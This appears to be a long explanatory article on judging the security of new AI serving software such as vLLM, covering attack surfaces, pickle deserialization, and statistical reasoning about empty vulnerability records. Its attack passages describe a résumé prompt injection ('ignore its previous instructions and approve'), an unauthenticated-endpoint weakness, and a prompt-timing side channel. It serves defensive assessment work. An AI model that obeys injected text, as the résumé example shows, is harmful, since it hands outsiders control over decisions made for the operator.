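# Assessing the security of new AI software whose attack surface has not been tested

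## New AI software, its attack surface and its record of flaws

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers that does nothing until other programs load it, feed it text and pass on its output. These programs include libraries, inference servers (software that loads a trained model and answers requests with it) and agent frameworks, which connect a model to tools such as a web browser or a command line. Many of them are only a few years old. Buyers assessing such a program's security often start with its public record of flaws, which may well be empty for a new program. How much they can infer from an empty record depends on what the software exposes to outsiders and how flaws become public.

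A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make software do what its owner did not permit. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's developers, so they have no fix ready when an attacker first uses it. A CVE (short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is an entry in the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities. The attack surface is all the points at which an outsider's data or commands can reach a system. The glossary entry *attack surface* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also includes the points where an attacker can try to get data out, which matters for AI servers that many customers share.

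What counts as a vulnerability is less clear than the definition suggests. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), an insecure default setting should normally count as a vulnerability, but a well-documented change that an authorised user makes to the defaults should not. So a dangerous option that an operator turns on despite a warning enlarges the attack surface without appearing in the catalogue. AI servers have many such options.

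### One request, from the web to the tools

Suppose a company runs a question-answering service on vLLM, an open-source inference server, using one machine with four graphics processors (GPUs). According to vLLM's *Architecture Overview*, this setup starts six processes: an API server that receives web requests, an engine core that schedules the work, and a worker for each GPU. One setup with eight GPUs starts 17.

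The API server receives a customer's request, splits the text into tokens (the word fragments that a model works on) and loads any images or audio. The customer controls the text, the accompanying settings and, often, the web addresses from which the server fetches media. vLLM's *Security* guide says that an address may point into the operator's internal network, so that the server fetches something the customer could not reach. It also says that a payload of a few hundred bytes may unpack into hundreds of gigabytes of memory. The maintainers have built in a limit against such payloads, but the operator has to supply a list of permitted domains to guard against malicious addresses.

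In vLLM, the API key, a password that client programs send with each request, protects only web paths that begin with /v1 and a few similar prefixes. Without the key, a client can still use the same model through /invocations, halt the service through /pause, and alter the model itself through /update_weights. vLLM's maintainers tell operators to put a reverse proxy in front, a server that lets through only requests for listed paths. OpenVINO Model Server, another inference server, has no access restrictions or encryption of its own on its request endpoints, according to OpenVINO's *Security Considerations*, and depends on network settings for both.

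Behind the web interface, the processes pass the request to each other through sockets, the endpoints of a connection between two programs. An ordinary customer influences only the content of these messages, but anyone who can reach a socket directly can write the whole message. In principle no outsider can reach one, but traffic between machines in a vLLM cluster is insecure by default. PyTorch, the machine-learning library that vLLM runs on, can also open a port that listens on every network interface, even when vLLM runs on a single machine. PyTorch's developers meant this layer for internal use, so it has no authorisation, sends messages unencrypted and accepts connections from anywhere. Its safety depends on a firewall that the operator sets up, and a reviewer who reads only vLLM's code cannot tell whether that firewall exists. The maintainers openly leave this protection to the operator.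 OSV's *Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in vLLM Multi-Node Cluster Configuration* records that they left a flaw unfixed in the sockets of an older engine, which was already off by default, and advised using a secure network.

Each worker also loads the model from a file, often one made by a stranger who controls every byte of it. Many model files, including those in PyTorch's traditional format, contain pickle data. Pickle is Python's built-in way of turning a program's objects into a stream of bytes and back. To allow almost any kind of object to be rebuilt, the stream can contain the name of a function and its arguments, and the loading program imports and calls that function. By default, pickle does not restrict the stream to harmless functions. Python's *pickle* documentation includes a one-line stream that runs an operating-system command when loaded. Rebuilding program objects from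 untrusted data in a way that can run the sender's code is called unsafe deserialization.

JSON, a text format for simple values such as numbers, strings and lists, is a safer choice because it does not in itself carry this danger. A programmer can also restrict the pickle loader to a short list of permitted functions, though Python's developers caution that the list needs care. Cache folders are worth checking as well as model files. vLLM loads its own cache folders without verifying their integrity, and some of the formats in them can run code, so anyone who can write to those folders may be able to take over the server.

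Many services look up documents relevant to a user's question and paste them into the prompt beside the operator's instructions. Anyone who writes such a document controls part of the model's input without contacting the service. Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that makes it follow an outsider's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores résumés. A candidate hides a line in the résumé telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application, and the model follows it. This works because a language model predicts the next token from all the text so far, and nothing in that process enforces a boundary between instructions and data.

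The model's output may in turn call a tool. Outsiders control this step indirectly, through any text they got into the prompt. vLLM comes with an optional connection to a demonstration tool that runs model-written Python code inside a container, a partly sealed environment on the same machine. The container has no network isolation by default, and vLLM's maintainers point out that code inside it might attack the unprotected PyTorch ports. A sentence in a retrieved document could therefore lead the model to write code that sends traffic to a port the firewall hides from the internet. David C describes the worst case as whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the tools.

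Customers who share a server can also learn how one another's prompts begin. When a new prompt starts with the same text as an earlier one, vLLM reuses stored computation and the answer starts sooner. One customer can therefore test guesses about the start of another's prompt by timing the first token. The attack needs no malformed input or stolen password. The operator can prevent it by giving each customer a secret value that keeps their stored computation separate.

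### Flaws in code and failures of behaviour

A pickle loader that accepts untrusted files is a flaw in ordinary code, and someone can find it by reading the source. Fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs and watching for crashes, reveals other coding errors. Once developers understand such a flaw, they can usually patch it.

When a model follows an instruction hidden in a résumé, an attack called prompt injection, there is no faulty line of code to repair. Testers look for this kind of failure by trying many wordings, but the same wording may work on one attempt and fail on the next. A filter that blocks one phrase leaves countless paraphrases unblocked. David C contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. Parameterised queries fix that flaw by keeping the text separate from the command. David C thinks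 prompt injection may never have such a fix, so designers should limit what the system can do when an injection succeeds.

The flaws in public records are mostly coding errors. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, collected 295 security advisories that mention language-model software, all published by the code-hosting site GitHub between January 2025 and January 2026. The most common errors were familiar ones. Code injection appeared 24 times, and unsafe deserialization and command injection appeared 22 times each. The researchers found no new class of coding error specific to language models.

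They then read 100 of the advisories to see what part the model played. Prompt injection was involved in 18, and the system gave the model too much power to act in 20. Ten advisories had both problems. In one of these, the attacker's prompt shaped the arguments of a tool call, and weak checks let those arguments reach a point where they could run. A patch closes that route but leaves the model as easy to steer as before. The standard fields of an advisory don't record the model's part in a flaw, so searching by type of flaw will mostly turn up the coding error. The sample also covers only disclosed flaws, so its proportions depend partly on what people look for and report.

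### What makes the software immature

Software is immature, as the term is used here, when few people have had the time or reason to attack it in its current form. Age is the most obvious factor. Shifat and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 1,396 vulnerability reports on 698 Python packages, in which flaws often took more than three years to be found. A library first released in 2025 has not existed that long, so even if it is no worse than the average package, most of its flaws may still be undiscovered.

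A project's age can mislead, though, because an old project may contain new code. vLLM's developers replaced their original engine with a second one, and a guided tour of the internals from vLLM cautions that class names and details may change. The socket flaw mentioned above does not affect the new engine, but any testing that people had done on the old one lost much of its value. The maintainers acknowledge in the vLLM overview that their design makes single components hard to test alone. They offer a workaround and add that many of their tests exercise the whole system. Such tests are good at confirming that legitimate requests succeed, but a hostile request may take a path that none of them covers.

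Anyone may inspect open-source code, but that is no evidence that anyone has, and reviewers are scarcer than the word "open" implies. A 2024 opinion article, Help Net Security's *Open-source security in AI*, accuses AI companies of taking comfort in community review that never considered AI uses. It argues that most of the libraries involved predate the generative AI boom and were written by developers who did not foresee it. Components now receive untrusted data that the surrounding code assumes is safe. The article is an appeal for funding and does not count the affected libraries, but its description fits PyTorch's communication layer well, which was built for private networks and now runs inside public-facing servers.

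Dependencies enlarge the attack surface further. A developer who installs one package also installs the packages it relies on, and theirs in turn. In the sample of 100 advisories that Shifat and colleagues read closely, 44 involved the supply chain (dependencies, plugins and surrounding infrastructure). Even a carefully reviewed server may therefore rely on software with a large unprobed surface, meaning the part of the attack surface that no competent tester is known to have examined.

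### How a flaw reaches the public record

A flaw appears in the public catalogue only after someone examines that part of the software, finds the flaw and reports it, and an authorised body adds it. A program has a clean record when it has no publicly known exploit, breach or vulnerability. The record can be clean because the software is sound, or because it has flaws and one of these steps has not happened.

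The detection probability is the chance that a flaw, if present, would have been found and reported by now. It is calculated by multiplying the chances of each step needed to find and report the flaw. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 50% chance that a competent person has examined the code around a particular flaw, a 40% chance that this person spots it, and an 80% chance that a report follows. The detection probability is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.16, so about five in six such flaws would remain unreported, even though none of the three chances is especially low.

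People are looking for software flaws more than they did. CVE submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025 (NIST, 2026), and *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that disclosures for the year had passed 100,000 by November. AI is part of the reason, and *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) found that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery. The CVE totals don't show whether anyone has examined a particular new library, and even a library that has been examined may have undiscovered flaws. David C has noticed that many web security specialists misunderstand prompt injection, and reviewers can miss a flaw when they expect a different kind.

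Someone who finds a flaw may also keep it secret. A zero-day is most valuable to an attacker while the developers do not know about it, and outsiders cannot tell that it exists, at least until somebody notices a breach. Honest finders also delay publication, because disclosure policies commonly include an embargo, a period in which nobody publishes the flaw while the developer prepares a fix.

The CVE Program catalogues only flaws that someone has disclosed or will disclose publicly, and its rules discourage entries for products that were never publicly available, such as a company's in-house AI service. The organisation with the most appropriate remit, often the supplier, gets the first chance to assign an entry. If a flaw is already public and that organisation declines or does not answer within 72 hours, a supervising body must decide whether the flaw is real and, if so, have another organisation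 assign the entry.

Entries also vary in quality. NIST lists every CVE in its National Vulnerability Database, but since April 2026 it has no longer aimed to add details, such as severity scores and lists of affected products, to all of them. Someone who searches by product name could miss an entry without a product list. Poireault (2026) reported in *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* that NIST asked in August for public comment on a redesign suited to AI-driven research. Some entries are also false. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* that the software company JFrog examined 55 CVEs from a single GitHub repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them. The invented flaws had reached the US government's database.

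## What a clean record can and cannot prove

A buyer who finds no publicly reported flaws in a new inference server still doesn't know whether someone will break into it. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that no observation can show that a system is secure. A single break-in shows that a system is insecure, but a system that has gone any length of time without one could still be broken into tomorrow.

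### Why nobody can observe that a system is secure

Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, defines Y as the set of all systems that will avoid bad outcomes, such as data theft. Any outcome can count as bad, so long as people recognise it when it happens. An operator whose server suffers a break-in knows that the server is outside Y, but nobody can observe that a server is inside Y, because membership depends on everything that has yet to happen. Herley calls such a set untestable. Herley had used a six-character lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but those years do not show that the password is in Y or refute someone who insists that a thief will eventually guess it.

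A prediction that someone will break into a server can't be refuted unless it has a deadline. If the deadline is the end of next year, anyone can test the prediction by watching the server until then. The result covers only that period.

People often replace Y with a set that they can check. Let Yg be the set of systems that meet a list of security goals. Membership of Yg is observable, since an auditor can see whether a server requires a key on every web path and rejects model files that contain pickle data. Yg is a good substitute only if its members also lie in Y, and an attacker can disprove that by breaking into one of them through a route that the list left out. People usually respond by adding the new route to the list. Herley points out that this response shows they were aiming at Y all along.

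Another substitute is K, the set of systems to which bad outcomes cannot happen. Every member of K is in Y, because what cannot happen will not happen. But K is also untestable, because nobody can observe that something is impossible. Someone would have to prove it, starting from assumptions about the attacker, such as that a certain calculation would take anyone too long to finish. Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, trace this to the old philosophical distinction between deduction and induction. Deductive conclusions follow with certainty from their premises, but they contain nothing about the world that was not already in those premises. Induction generalises from observations and can always fail, as "all swans are white" fails at the first black swan. A clean record supports only an inductive conclusion. Proof, the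 subject of a later section, is the main alternative, and its value depends on how well its premises fit the running software.

### Why nobody can show that a defence is unnecessary

Herley's reasoning also applies to warnings. The claim "you are insecure unless you do X" means that every secure system does X. To refute it, someone would have to show that a system is secure without doing X. Nobody can observe that a system is secure, so nobody can refute the claim, whatever X is.

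Suppose a consultant tells an operator that an inference server is insecure unless a filter screens every prompt for suspicious wording. The operator points to a server that has run for five years without a filter or a breach. The consultant answers that the breach has not happened yet. The consultant could defend any measure, useful or useless, with the same answer.

The consultant might instead make the milder claim that the filter improves security, which Herley also considers. The claim has support if servers with the filter suffer fewer break-ins than servers without it. But if the two groups fare alike, the consultant can still defend it. The filter may be a backup that matters only when another defence fails, just as passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have the same experience until a ship sinks. Attackers may currently have an easier route. Or the attack may be too rare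 to show up. If it affects one user per million each year, a researcher would probably have to follow millions of users for several years to see a difference. Each of these explanations is sometimes correct, but someone who accepts them every time lets no evidence count against the claim.

Herley's remedy is to state when the measure should make a visible difference. The consultant could predict that the server with the filter will obey fewer of a fixed set of 1,000 prompt injections than the server without it. Equal results would refute the claim. Some of the advice from vLLM's maintainers already has this form. For example, an operator can try the /pause path without a key on a test machine and see within a minute whether a proxy is needed.

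Where advice lacks such a test, defences accumulate, because a newly discovered attack can add a measure to the list but no observation can remove one. Herley describes this as a ratchet. The burden is tolerable when a measure takes effort only once, but much greater when people must repeat it every day. The list can even become impossible to follow. For example, using a different password for each account is sufficient to stop a breach at one account from spreading to another. Someone who treats this rule as necessary and has 100 accounts, each with a random 40-bit password, must memorise 4,525 random bits, which is about as hard as learning the first 1,362 places of pi.

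Nobody can rank the measures by importance either, because there are no measured effects to compare. Herley cites a survey of 231 security experts who disagreed widely about which advice to ordinary users mattered most. Herley concludes only that people who follow the measures get no feedback on whether they work, not that the measures are worthless. Likewise, the operator of a new AI server who follows a long hardening checklist cannot tell from a clean record which items helped.

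### What silence is worth

Herley's argument is about proof and refutation, but a buyer can change a belief without either. Herley accepts this, and thinks probability estimates are very useful in practice when they account for the limits on attackers' knowledge and money. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability from evidence, shows how much a clean record should change a belief.

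Let p be the probability, before anyone looks at the record, that the software contains an exploitable flaw. Let d be the detection probability for such a flaw. Assume for simplicity that nobody files false reports. A clean record can then arise in two ways. Either the software has a flaw and everyone missed it, which has probability p(1 − d), or it has no flaw, which has probability 1 − p. The probability that a flaw exists, given a clean record, is the share that the missed flaws make up of the total:

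p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

For illustration, suppose p is 0.9 for a new and complicated server. If hardly anyone has searched and d is 0.05, the formula gives 0.855 / 0.955, or about 0.90, so the clean record barely changes the estimate. The probability falls to about 0.47 if d is 0.9, and to about 0.08 if d is 0.99. The detection probability of 0.16 from the previous section's invented figures would lower it only from 0.90 to 0.88.

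| Detection probability d | Starting from p = 0.5 | Starting from p = 0.9 | Starting from p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.50 |

In this calculation, a clean record lowers the probability of a flaw unless the detection probability, d, is zero. How much it lowers it depends on the search. A buyer who starts with a 0.9 probability of a flaw needs a d of about 0.89 to reach even odds, and about 0.994 to bring the probability down to 5%. Another year without a reported flaw adds no evidence if nobody searched during that year.

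Decades without a published attack proved very little about the security of the cryptographic processors that banks use to protect the PINs customers type into cash machines. According to Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, these devices had been around for some 20 years, and few people outside the payment industry had paid them any attention. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, and many more soon followed, leaving the technology largely ineffective. The devices had been just as weak before then, but the probability of anyone finding the flaws had been low.

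The formula does not distinguish between one flaw and many. Suppose a server has 20 flaws, each with an independent 5% chance of having been reported. The chance that none has been reported is 0.95^20, or about 36%. With only one such flaw, the chance is 95%. A clean record is therefore better evidence against a server having many flaws than against it having one well-hidden flaw, which may be all an attacker needs.

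### Counting trials without a failure

The detection probability is usually a guess, but sometimes an operator has a count, such as a million requests handled without a failure. If each request fails with probability f, independently of the others, the chance of n requests without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. The largest f that gives a clean run at least a 5% chance is the solution to (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) ≈ −3. For small f, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so f ≈ 3/n.

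The rule of three puts the failure rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence, after n trials without a failure. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule, for samples larger than 30, to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. For the server with a million clean requests, the limit is about three failures per million. If the server handles a million requests a day, the operator still cannot rule out three failures a day.

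A medical example shows how weak such a limit can be. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give to patients before a scan. The old agent caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, or 0.15%. None of the first 167 patients given the new agent had such a reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the known risk of the old agent. The clean record is evidence, but it does not establish that the new agent is even as safe as the old one.

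Winkler and colleagues then consider what doctors might reasonably have believed beforehand. Suppose they expected the new agent to carry about the same risk as the old one, 0.15%, and were 95% sure that the risk was below 0.75%. After the same 167 patients, they should be 95% sure that it is below 0.11%. That is about a sixteenth of the limit from the rule of three, and the whole difference comes from the starting belief. Choosing a neutral starting belief doesn't avoid the problem, because statisticians use several, and for these patients they lead to upper limits from almost zero to 1.8%. In most statistical problems, plentiful data would outweigh such differences, but a run with no failures contains too little information to do so.

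Quoting the worst case to be safe can also backfire. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The rule of three puts the test's false-positive rate at no more than 3/13,000. With that cautious figure, the chance that she had the disorder is 1.8%. With the paper's best estimate of the false-positive rate, 1 in 14,000, it is 5.3%. Similarly, if an operator cautiously assumes a high false-alarm rate for an intrusion alarm that has never gone off before, a real break-in becomes easier to dismiss.

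### Hours without a failure

For software that runs continuously, the natural way to measure a clean record is in hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked what to expect from a program that has run for a given time without failing. They were thinking of aircraft and nuclear plants, but the calculation applies to any program.

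They assume that failures strike at random at a constant average rate λ, so the chance of surviving t hours is e^(−λt). Nobody knows λ. To represent an observer who brings no knowledge to the problem, they begin with a flat prior, which gives every possible failure rate the same weight. After t₀ hours without a failure, high rates look less plausible, and Bayes' rule gives each rate the weight t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of survival over all the rates, with these weights, gives the probability of another t hours without a failure:

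t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the result is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. Its chance of lasting another 9,000 is 10%. For even odds of a billion more hours without a failure, an observer would first have to watch the program run that long without failing.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that the flat prior is rather unrealistic, because it treats absurdly high failure rates as just as credible as low ones. Their general formula allows other starting beliefs, and one that favours low rates can raise the chance of another 1,000 hours from 50% to about 71%, so the even odds are a rough guide. Their more robust finding is that a short test can add very little to a belief. They consider an observer who, after 1,000 clean hours, gives a program an even chance of lasting a million. In one of their examples, the observer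 must have put that chance at 46% before the test, so the 1,000 hours added only four percentage points.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, calculates how long testing would take without such prior beliefs. Its example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which gives an average time to failure of about 10 billion hours. Testers running one copy should expect to wait about 1.14 million years for it to fail. With 10,000 copies running side by side, they would still wait 114 years, and a single failure would give them only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

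Butler and Finelli found one exception. If a system rarely receives inputs in use, and testers can feed it inputs quickly, they can compress years of use into days of testing. At a tenth of a second per test, a system that handles one input a month would need only 16 days. But they caution that such systems usually take longer to process each input, and that someone must also check every answer. Computers have become much faster since then. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back after 20 years and agreed that simulation now makes very long tests feasible. Testers then have to worry more about whether the simulation is faithful and whether the program that judges the answers can be trusted. They also objected to readers who thought they had claimed a fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and on how much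 evidence people can collect.

Few buyers of an AI server need a failure rate as low as one in a billion flights, and a record without failures can support more modest goals. By the rule of three, an operator who wants 95% confidence in less than one failure a year needs three years of operation without a failure, or three months on twelve servers. The record counts as evidence only while the software stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount, and that only another long run without failures would show that a repair had done no harm. If a project releases a new version every few weeks, its users may never collect three months of evidence on any one version.

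### Inputs that an attacker chooses

All these calculations assume that test inputs arrive in the same proportions as inputs in later use. Engineers call those proportions the operational profile. The assumption is often reasonable for ordinary customers, but an attacker breaks it by looking for an input that ordinary customers never send.

Suppose a certain malformed image gives the sender control of an inference server, and one ordinary request in a trillion contains such an image. At a million requests a day, the operator should expect to wait about 2,700 years for an accident. An attacker who finds the flaw in the source code can send the image immediately. A million clean requests show that fewer than three ordinary requests in a million cause trouble, but that limit doesn't apply to requests an attacker chooses. Real flaws can be this rare. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large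 systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running, and the section on code audits describes a flaw in the video software FFmpeg that depended on a rare input.

The same mathematics might work with a different measure of exposure. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) tentatively proposed replacing time with attackers' effort, including their money, skill and hours. A system that nobody attacks can run indefinitely without a breach, so calendar time is weak evidence of its resistance. By the proposed measure, a server that has withstood 1,000 hours of skilled attack has a better record than one that has sat unnoticed for ten years. However, operators seldom know how much effort attackers have made, because attackers do not report it.

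Attackers also learn, whereas the even odds for another 1,000 hours depend on a constant failure rate, under which past hours have no effect on the next one. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of an attacker who tries passwords from a finite list without repeating any. Each wrong guess shortens the list and makes the next guess more likely to succeed, and the attacker could sell the shortened list. An attacker may also abandon one method and invent another that neither side had thought of at the start. For these reasons, they say, security never has the fixed operational profile that reliability calculations require.

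But they raise an objection to their own argument. A system's owner sees only that unexpected inputs arrive, and it may matter little whether they came from a clever attacker or from nature. The objection is a fair defence of using probabilities for security, but it does not justify relying on the count of ordinary requests. The owner still needs to know how often unexpected inputs will come, and ordinary requests contain no information about that.

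Even an attacker with no special cunning has a statistical advantage over the defender. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson imagines a product with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one bug in that time. A defender with 10,000 times the resources tests for 10 million hours, which is a hundredth of a billion, so the chance that the defender has already found the attacker's bug is about 1%. Anderson gives the chance as 10%, which understates the defender's disadvantage. The defender may have fixed thousands of bugs and still be open to this attacker.

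The example assumes that all the bugs are equally hard to find and that both sides search at random. Anderson also describes two remedies. One repair may remove a whole family of bugs, as when developers replace pickle files with a safer format. Designers can also make the security-critical part so small that testers can find nearly all its bugs. In the Bayesian formula, the same search effort gives a much higher detection probability when the system is smaller.

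### What failure-free use still supports

Some security failures happen without an attacker. A server can leak private text by mixing up two customers' answers, and a memory error can stop the service under ordinary heavy use. Littlewood and colleagues consider accidental breaches the easiest to handle, because reliability methods apply to them directly. A long record of trouble-free use therefore lets an assessor put an upper limit on the estimated rate of accidents, provided that the record comes from the same version under similar use and that the operator could have noticed a failure. If one customer's text appeared in another's answer, for example, the operator may never have recorded it.

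A supplier may also cite the record of its earlier products. Littlewood and Wright (1995), in *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence*, calculated how much such a record should count. In their example, three earlier products, similar to the new one, had each handled 10 million demands without a failure. In most of the cases they tried, this history gave the new product about a 75% chance of handling its own first 10 million demands without a failure. A record of 10 million clean demands on the new product itself gave it a better than 90% chance of handling 10 million more. These odds are better than even because the model's starting beliefs put more weight on very reliable products. Both kinds of evidence together usually gave 98% or 99%. The calculation assumes that the products are similar, but a database company's first agent framework may have little in common with its databases.

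Evidence that software has no flaws at all supports a stronger claim than evidence that it seldom fails. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, use this idea to explain how regulators can approve aircraft software after a limited number of test flights. Keep p as the probability that a flaw exists, and let f be the chance that flawed software fails on any one use. The probability of surviving n uses is then:

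(1 − p) + p(1 − f)ⁿ

The chance that a program survives n uses without failing is the chance that it has no serious flaw, plus the chance that it has one that doesn't cause a failure in those uses. As n grows, the second chance shrinks towards zero, but the first doesn't change. Suppose careful development and checking justify 90% confidence that a program has no serious flaw, and that a flawed version would fail once in 1,000 uses. The chance of surviving 10,000 uses is then about 90%. If the program were certain to be flawed, it would be about 1 in 20,000. Rushby and colleagues add that regulators don't have to judge an aircraft type's safety over its whole life at once. They can approve a small fleet for six months and, if nothing fails, use that experience to justify a larger fleet for the next six.

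An attacker who knows the flaw can choose inputs that make f equal to 1, so the formula's second part falls to zero at the first attempt. The first part does not change, because software without a flaw withstands a chosen input as well as a random one. Against a capable attacker, the useful quantity is therefore 1 − p, the probability that the flaw is absent. A thorough search that finds nothing raises this probability, as the Bayesian formula shows, but another million ordinary requests barely affect it.

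Estimating 1 − p is difficult even in aviation. Rushby and colleagues offered their account as a theory for others to test, and suggested asking certifiers how many of 100 approved systems they would expect ever to fail. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that good development practice is evidence for such an estimate, because it aims at software without bugs rather than at a particular failure rate. They also complained that hardly anyone records how well the practices work. A buyer might still argue that a small file parser probably has no serious flaw. That argument fails for a language model that reads strangers' documents, because the model is already known to have the weakness that makes prompt injection possible.

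## Vulnerability databases and the effect of attention

The probability of detecting a flaw depends on how long a program has been available and how hard people have looked. Public databases record when each flaw became public but include almost nothing about the hours people spent searching, so researchers have to infer search effort from the timing of discoveries.

### The quiet months after a release

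Developers expect ordinary bugs to surface early because users run into the obvious ones soon after a release. Developers fix those, and reports become rarer as the remaining bugs get harder to trigger. If security flaws followed the same pattern, the first would appear quickly and each later one would take longer to find.

Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010), in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, found the opposite in most of the 700 releases they examined. These came from 38 popular packages, including Windows, Red Hat Linux, the Firefox browser and the Apache web server. The team collected more than 30,000 flaws disclosed between January 1999 and January 2008 from the CVE catalogue and the bulletins of seven security organisations. They counted only flaws for which someone had demonstrated a practical exploit. For each release, they compared the time from release to the first disclosed flaw,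 which they call the honeymoon, with the time from the first flaw to the second.

The honeymoon, the time from release to the first known vulnerability, was longer than the time from the first vulnerability to the second in 431 releases, or 62%. Its median length was 110 days, and it ranged from one day to more than three years. The median ratio of the honeymoon to the second interval was 1.54 overall and 1.8 for major releases.

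Clark and colleagues suggest that attackers must learn a system before they can find its flaws. A new program is at its weakest on the day of release, but few outsiders know it well. Once someone has found one flaw, the same knowledge and tools may make the next one easier to find, and news of the first may attract other attackers. The paper offers these as possible explanations and did not test them separately.

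The paper's best evidence comes from reused code. Of the first flaws, 77% also affected an earlier version. These flaws had gone unnoticed through the life of at least one previous release, so they can hardly have been easy to find. Reused code also shortened the honeymoon. The median ratio was almost twice as high when the first flaw was in new code as when it was inherited, which makes sense if attackers already knew the old code.

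A bare count of flaws can be misleading. People found 66 flaws in Windows Vista in its first year, against 119 in Windows XP, and Microsoft credited the lower number to a new development process. But XP had been on sale for six years by then, and people had found only 28 flaws in its first year.

The honeymoon effect is weaker than it appears from the figure of 62%. If flaws surfaced at a constant rate, the first wait would be longer than the second in half of all releases by chance. The share of releases with a longer first wait was 50% for 2001, 53% for 2003 and 49% for 2004, so in some years there was little or no effect. The 700 releases are also not independent, because one flaw in shared code can end the honeymoon of several versions on the same day.

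The result also leaves out flaws that were already public when the new version came out, which made up about 21% of the cases. Including them lowers the median wait to 83 days and the median ratio to 1.0, which is what a constant rate would produce.

The published ratios also do not fit together. The median is 1.23 for open-source releases and 1.48 for closed-source releases, but 1.54 overall, and a combined group cannot have a higher median than all of its parts. The two groups contain only 679 of the 700 releases, but the other 21 could explain the gap only if hardly any open-source ratios fell between 1.23 and 1.54.

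More importantly, nobody measured how much effort went into finding flaws. The same timing could arise if attackers knew the software well but waited until it had enough users to be worth attacking. The packages were also popular, and a release needs at least two disclosed flaws to have a ratio. A little-known AI library may go much longer than 110 days without a disclosed flaw because nobody is interested in it. On the other hand, the data end in early 2008, and people can now search much faster.

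Even so, the median wait is useful to a buyer. All the releases used to calculate it had exploitable flaws, yet half went at least 110 days before anyone disclosed a new one. If a buyer assumes a 0.5 chance that an existing flaw would be disclosed within 110 days, then 110 days without a disclosure would lower a starting probability of 0.9 that a release has an exploitable flaw only to 0.82.

### When flaws become rarer with age

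Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, found a more encouraging result for OpenBSD, a Unix-like operating system whose developers are known for auditing their own code. They followed the code that existed at the start of their study through 15 releases over seven and a half years, and reports of flaws in it became rarer.

The improvement was slow. Clark and colleagues write that the old code still accounted for 62% of all the flaws found, and that it took people more than two and a half years to report the first half of its flaws.

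The two results are compatible because they concern different periods. Clark and colleagues looked at the first months after each release, when outsiders are still learning the system. Ozment and Schechter followed one body of code for years, long enough for reviewers to use up part of a limited stock of flaws. Discoveries may therefore speed up at first and slow down later. Few reports come in during either phase, so a buyer cannot tell from a quiet record alone whether the search has hardly begun or has largely finished.

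Most new AI software is probably in the early phase. OpenBSD's old code also stayed the same while people examined it, whereas a project that keeps replacing its code, as vLLM did with its engine, keeps adding flaws that nobody has had time to find. A falling rate of reported vulnerabilities is a good sign only if people are still searching as hard as before.

### What the records on AI software contain

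The 295 GitHub advisories that Shifat and colleagues collected mostly describe familiar coding errors. The advisories have no field for a model's part in a flaw, so the researchers had to review the documentation of all 133 affected packages by hand to find out which involved language models. They judged that 84 packages existed mainly to run or coordinate language models, and these accounted for 226 of the advisories. Another 33 had little or no connection with language models and had turned up through keyword matches.

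Nearly two-thirds of the advisories were rated high or critical in severity, and about a fifth described flaws that still had no fix when the researchers collected the advisories. The researchers read 100 of the advisories closely and found none about misinformation or the leaking of system prompts, the hidden instructions that an operator gives a model. They caution that this may reflect what people report rather than what goes wrong.

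Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, found 890 known flaws in the 482 Python packages used by 52 open-source language-model projects. Half of the flaws stayed undisclosed for more than 56.2 months after the first affected version came out, compared with 39 months for Python packages in general.

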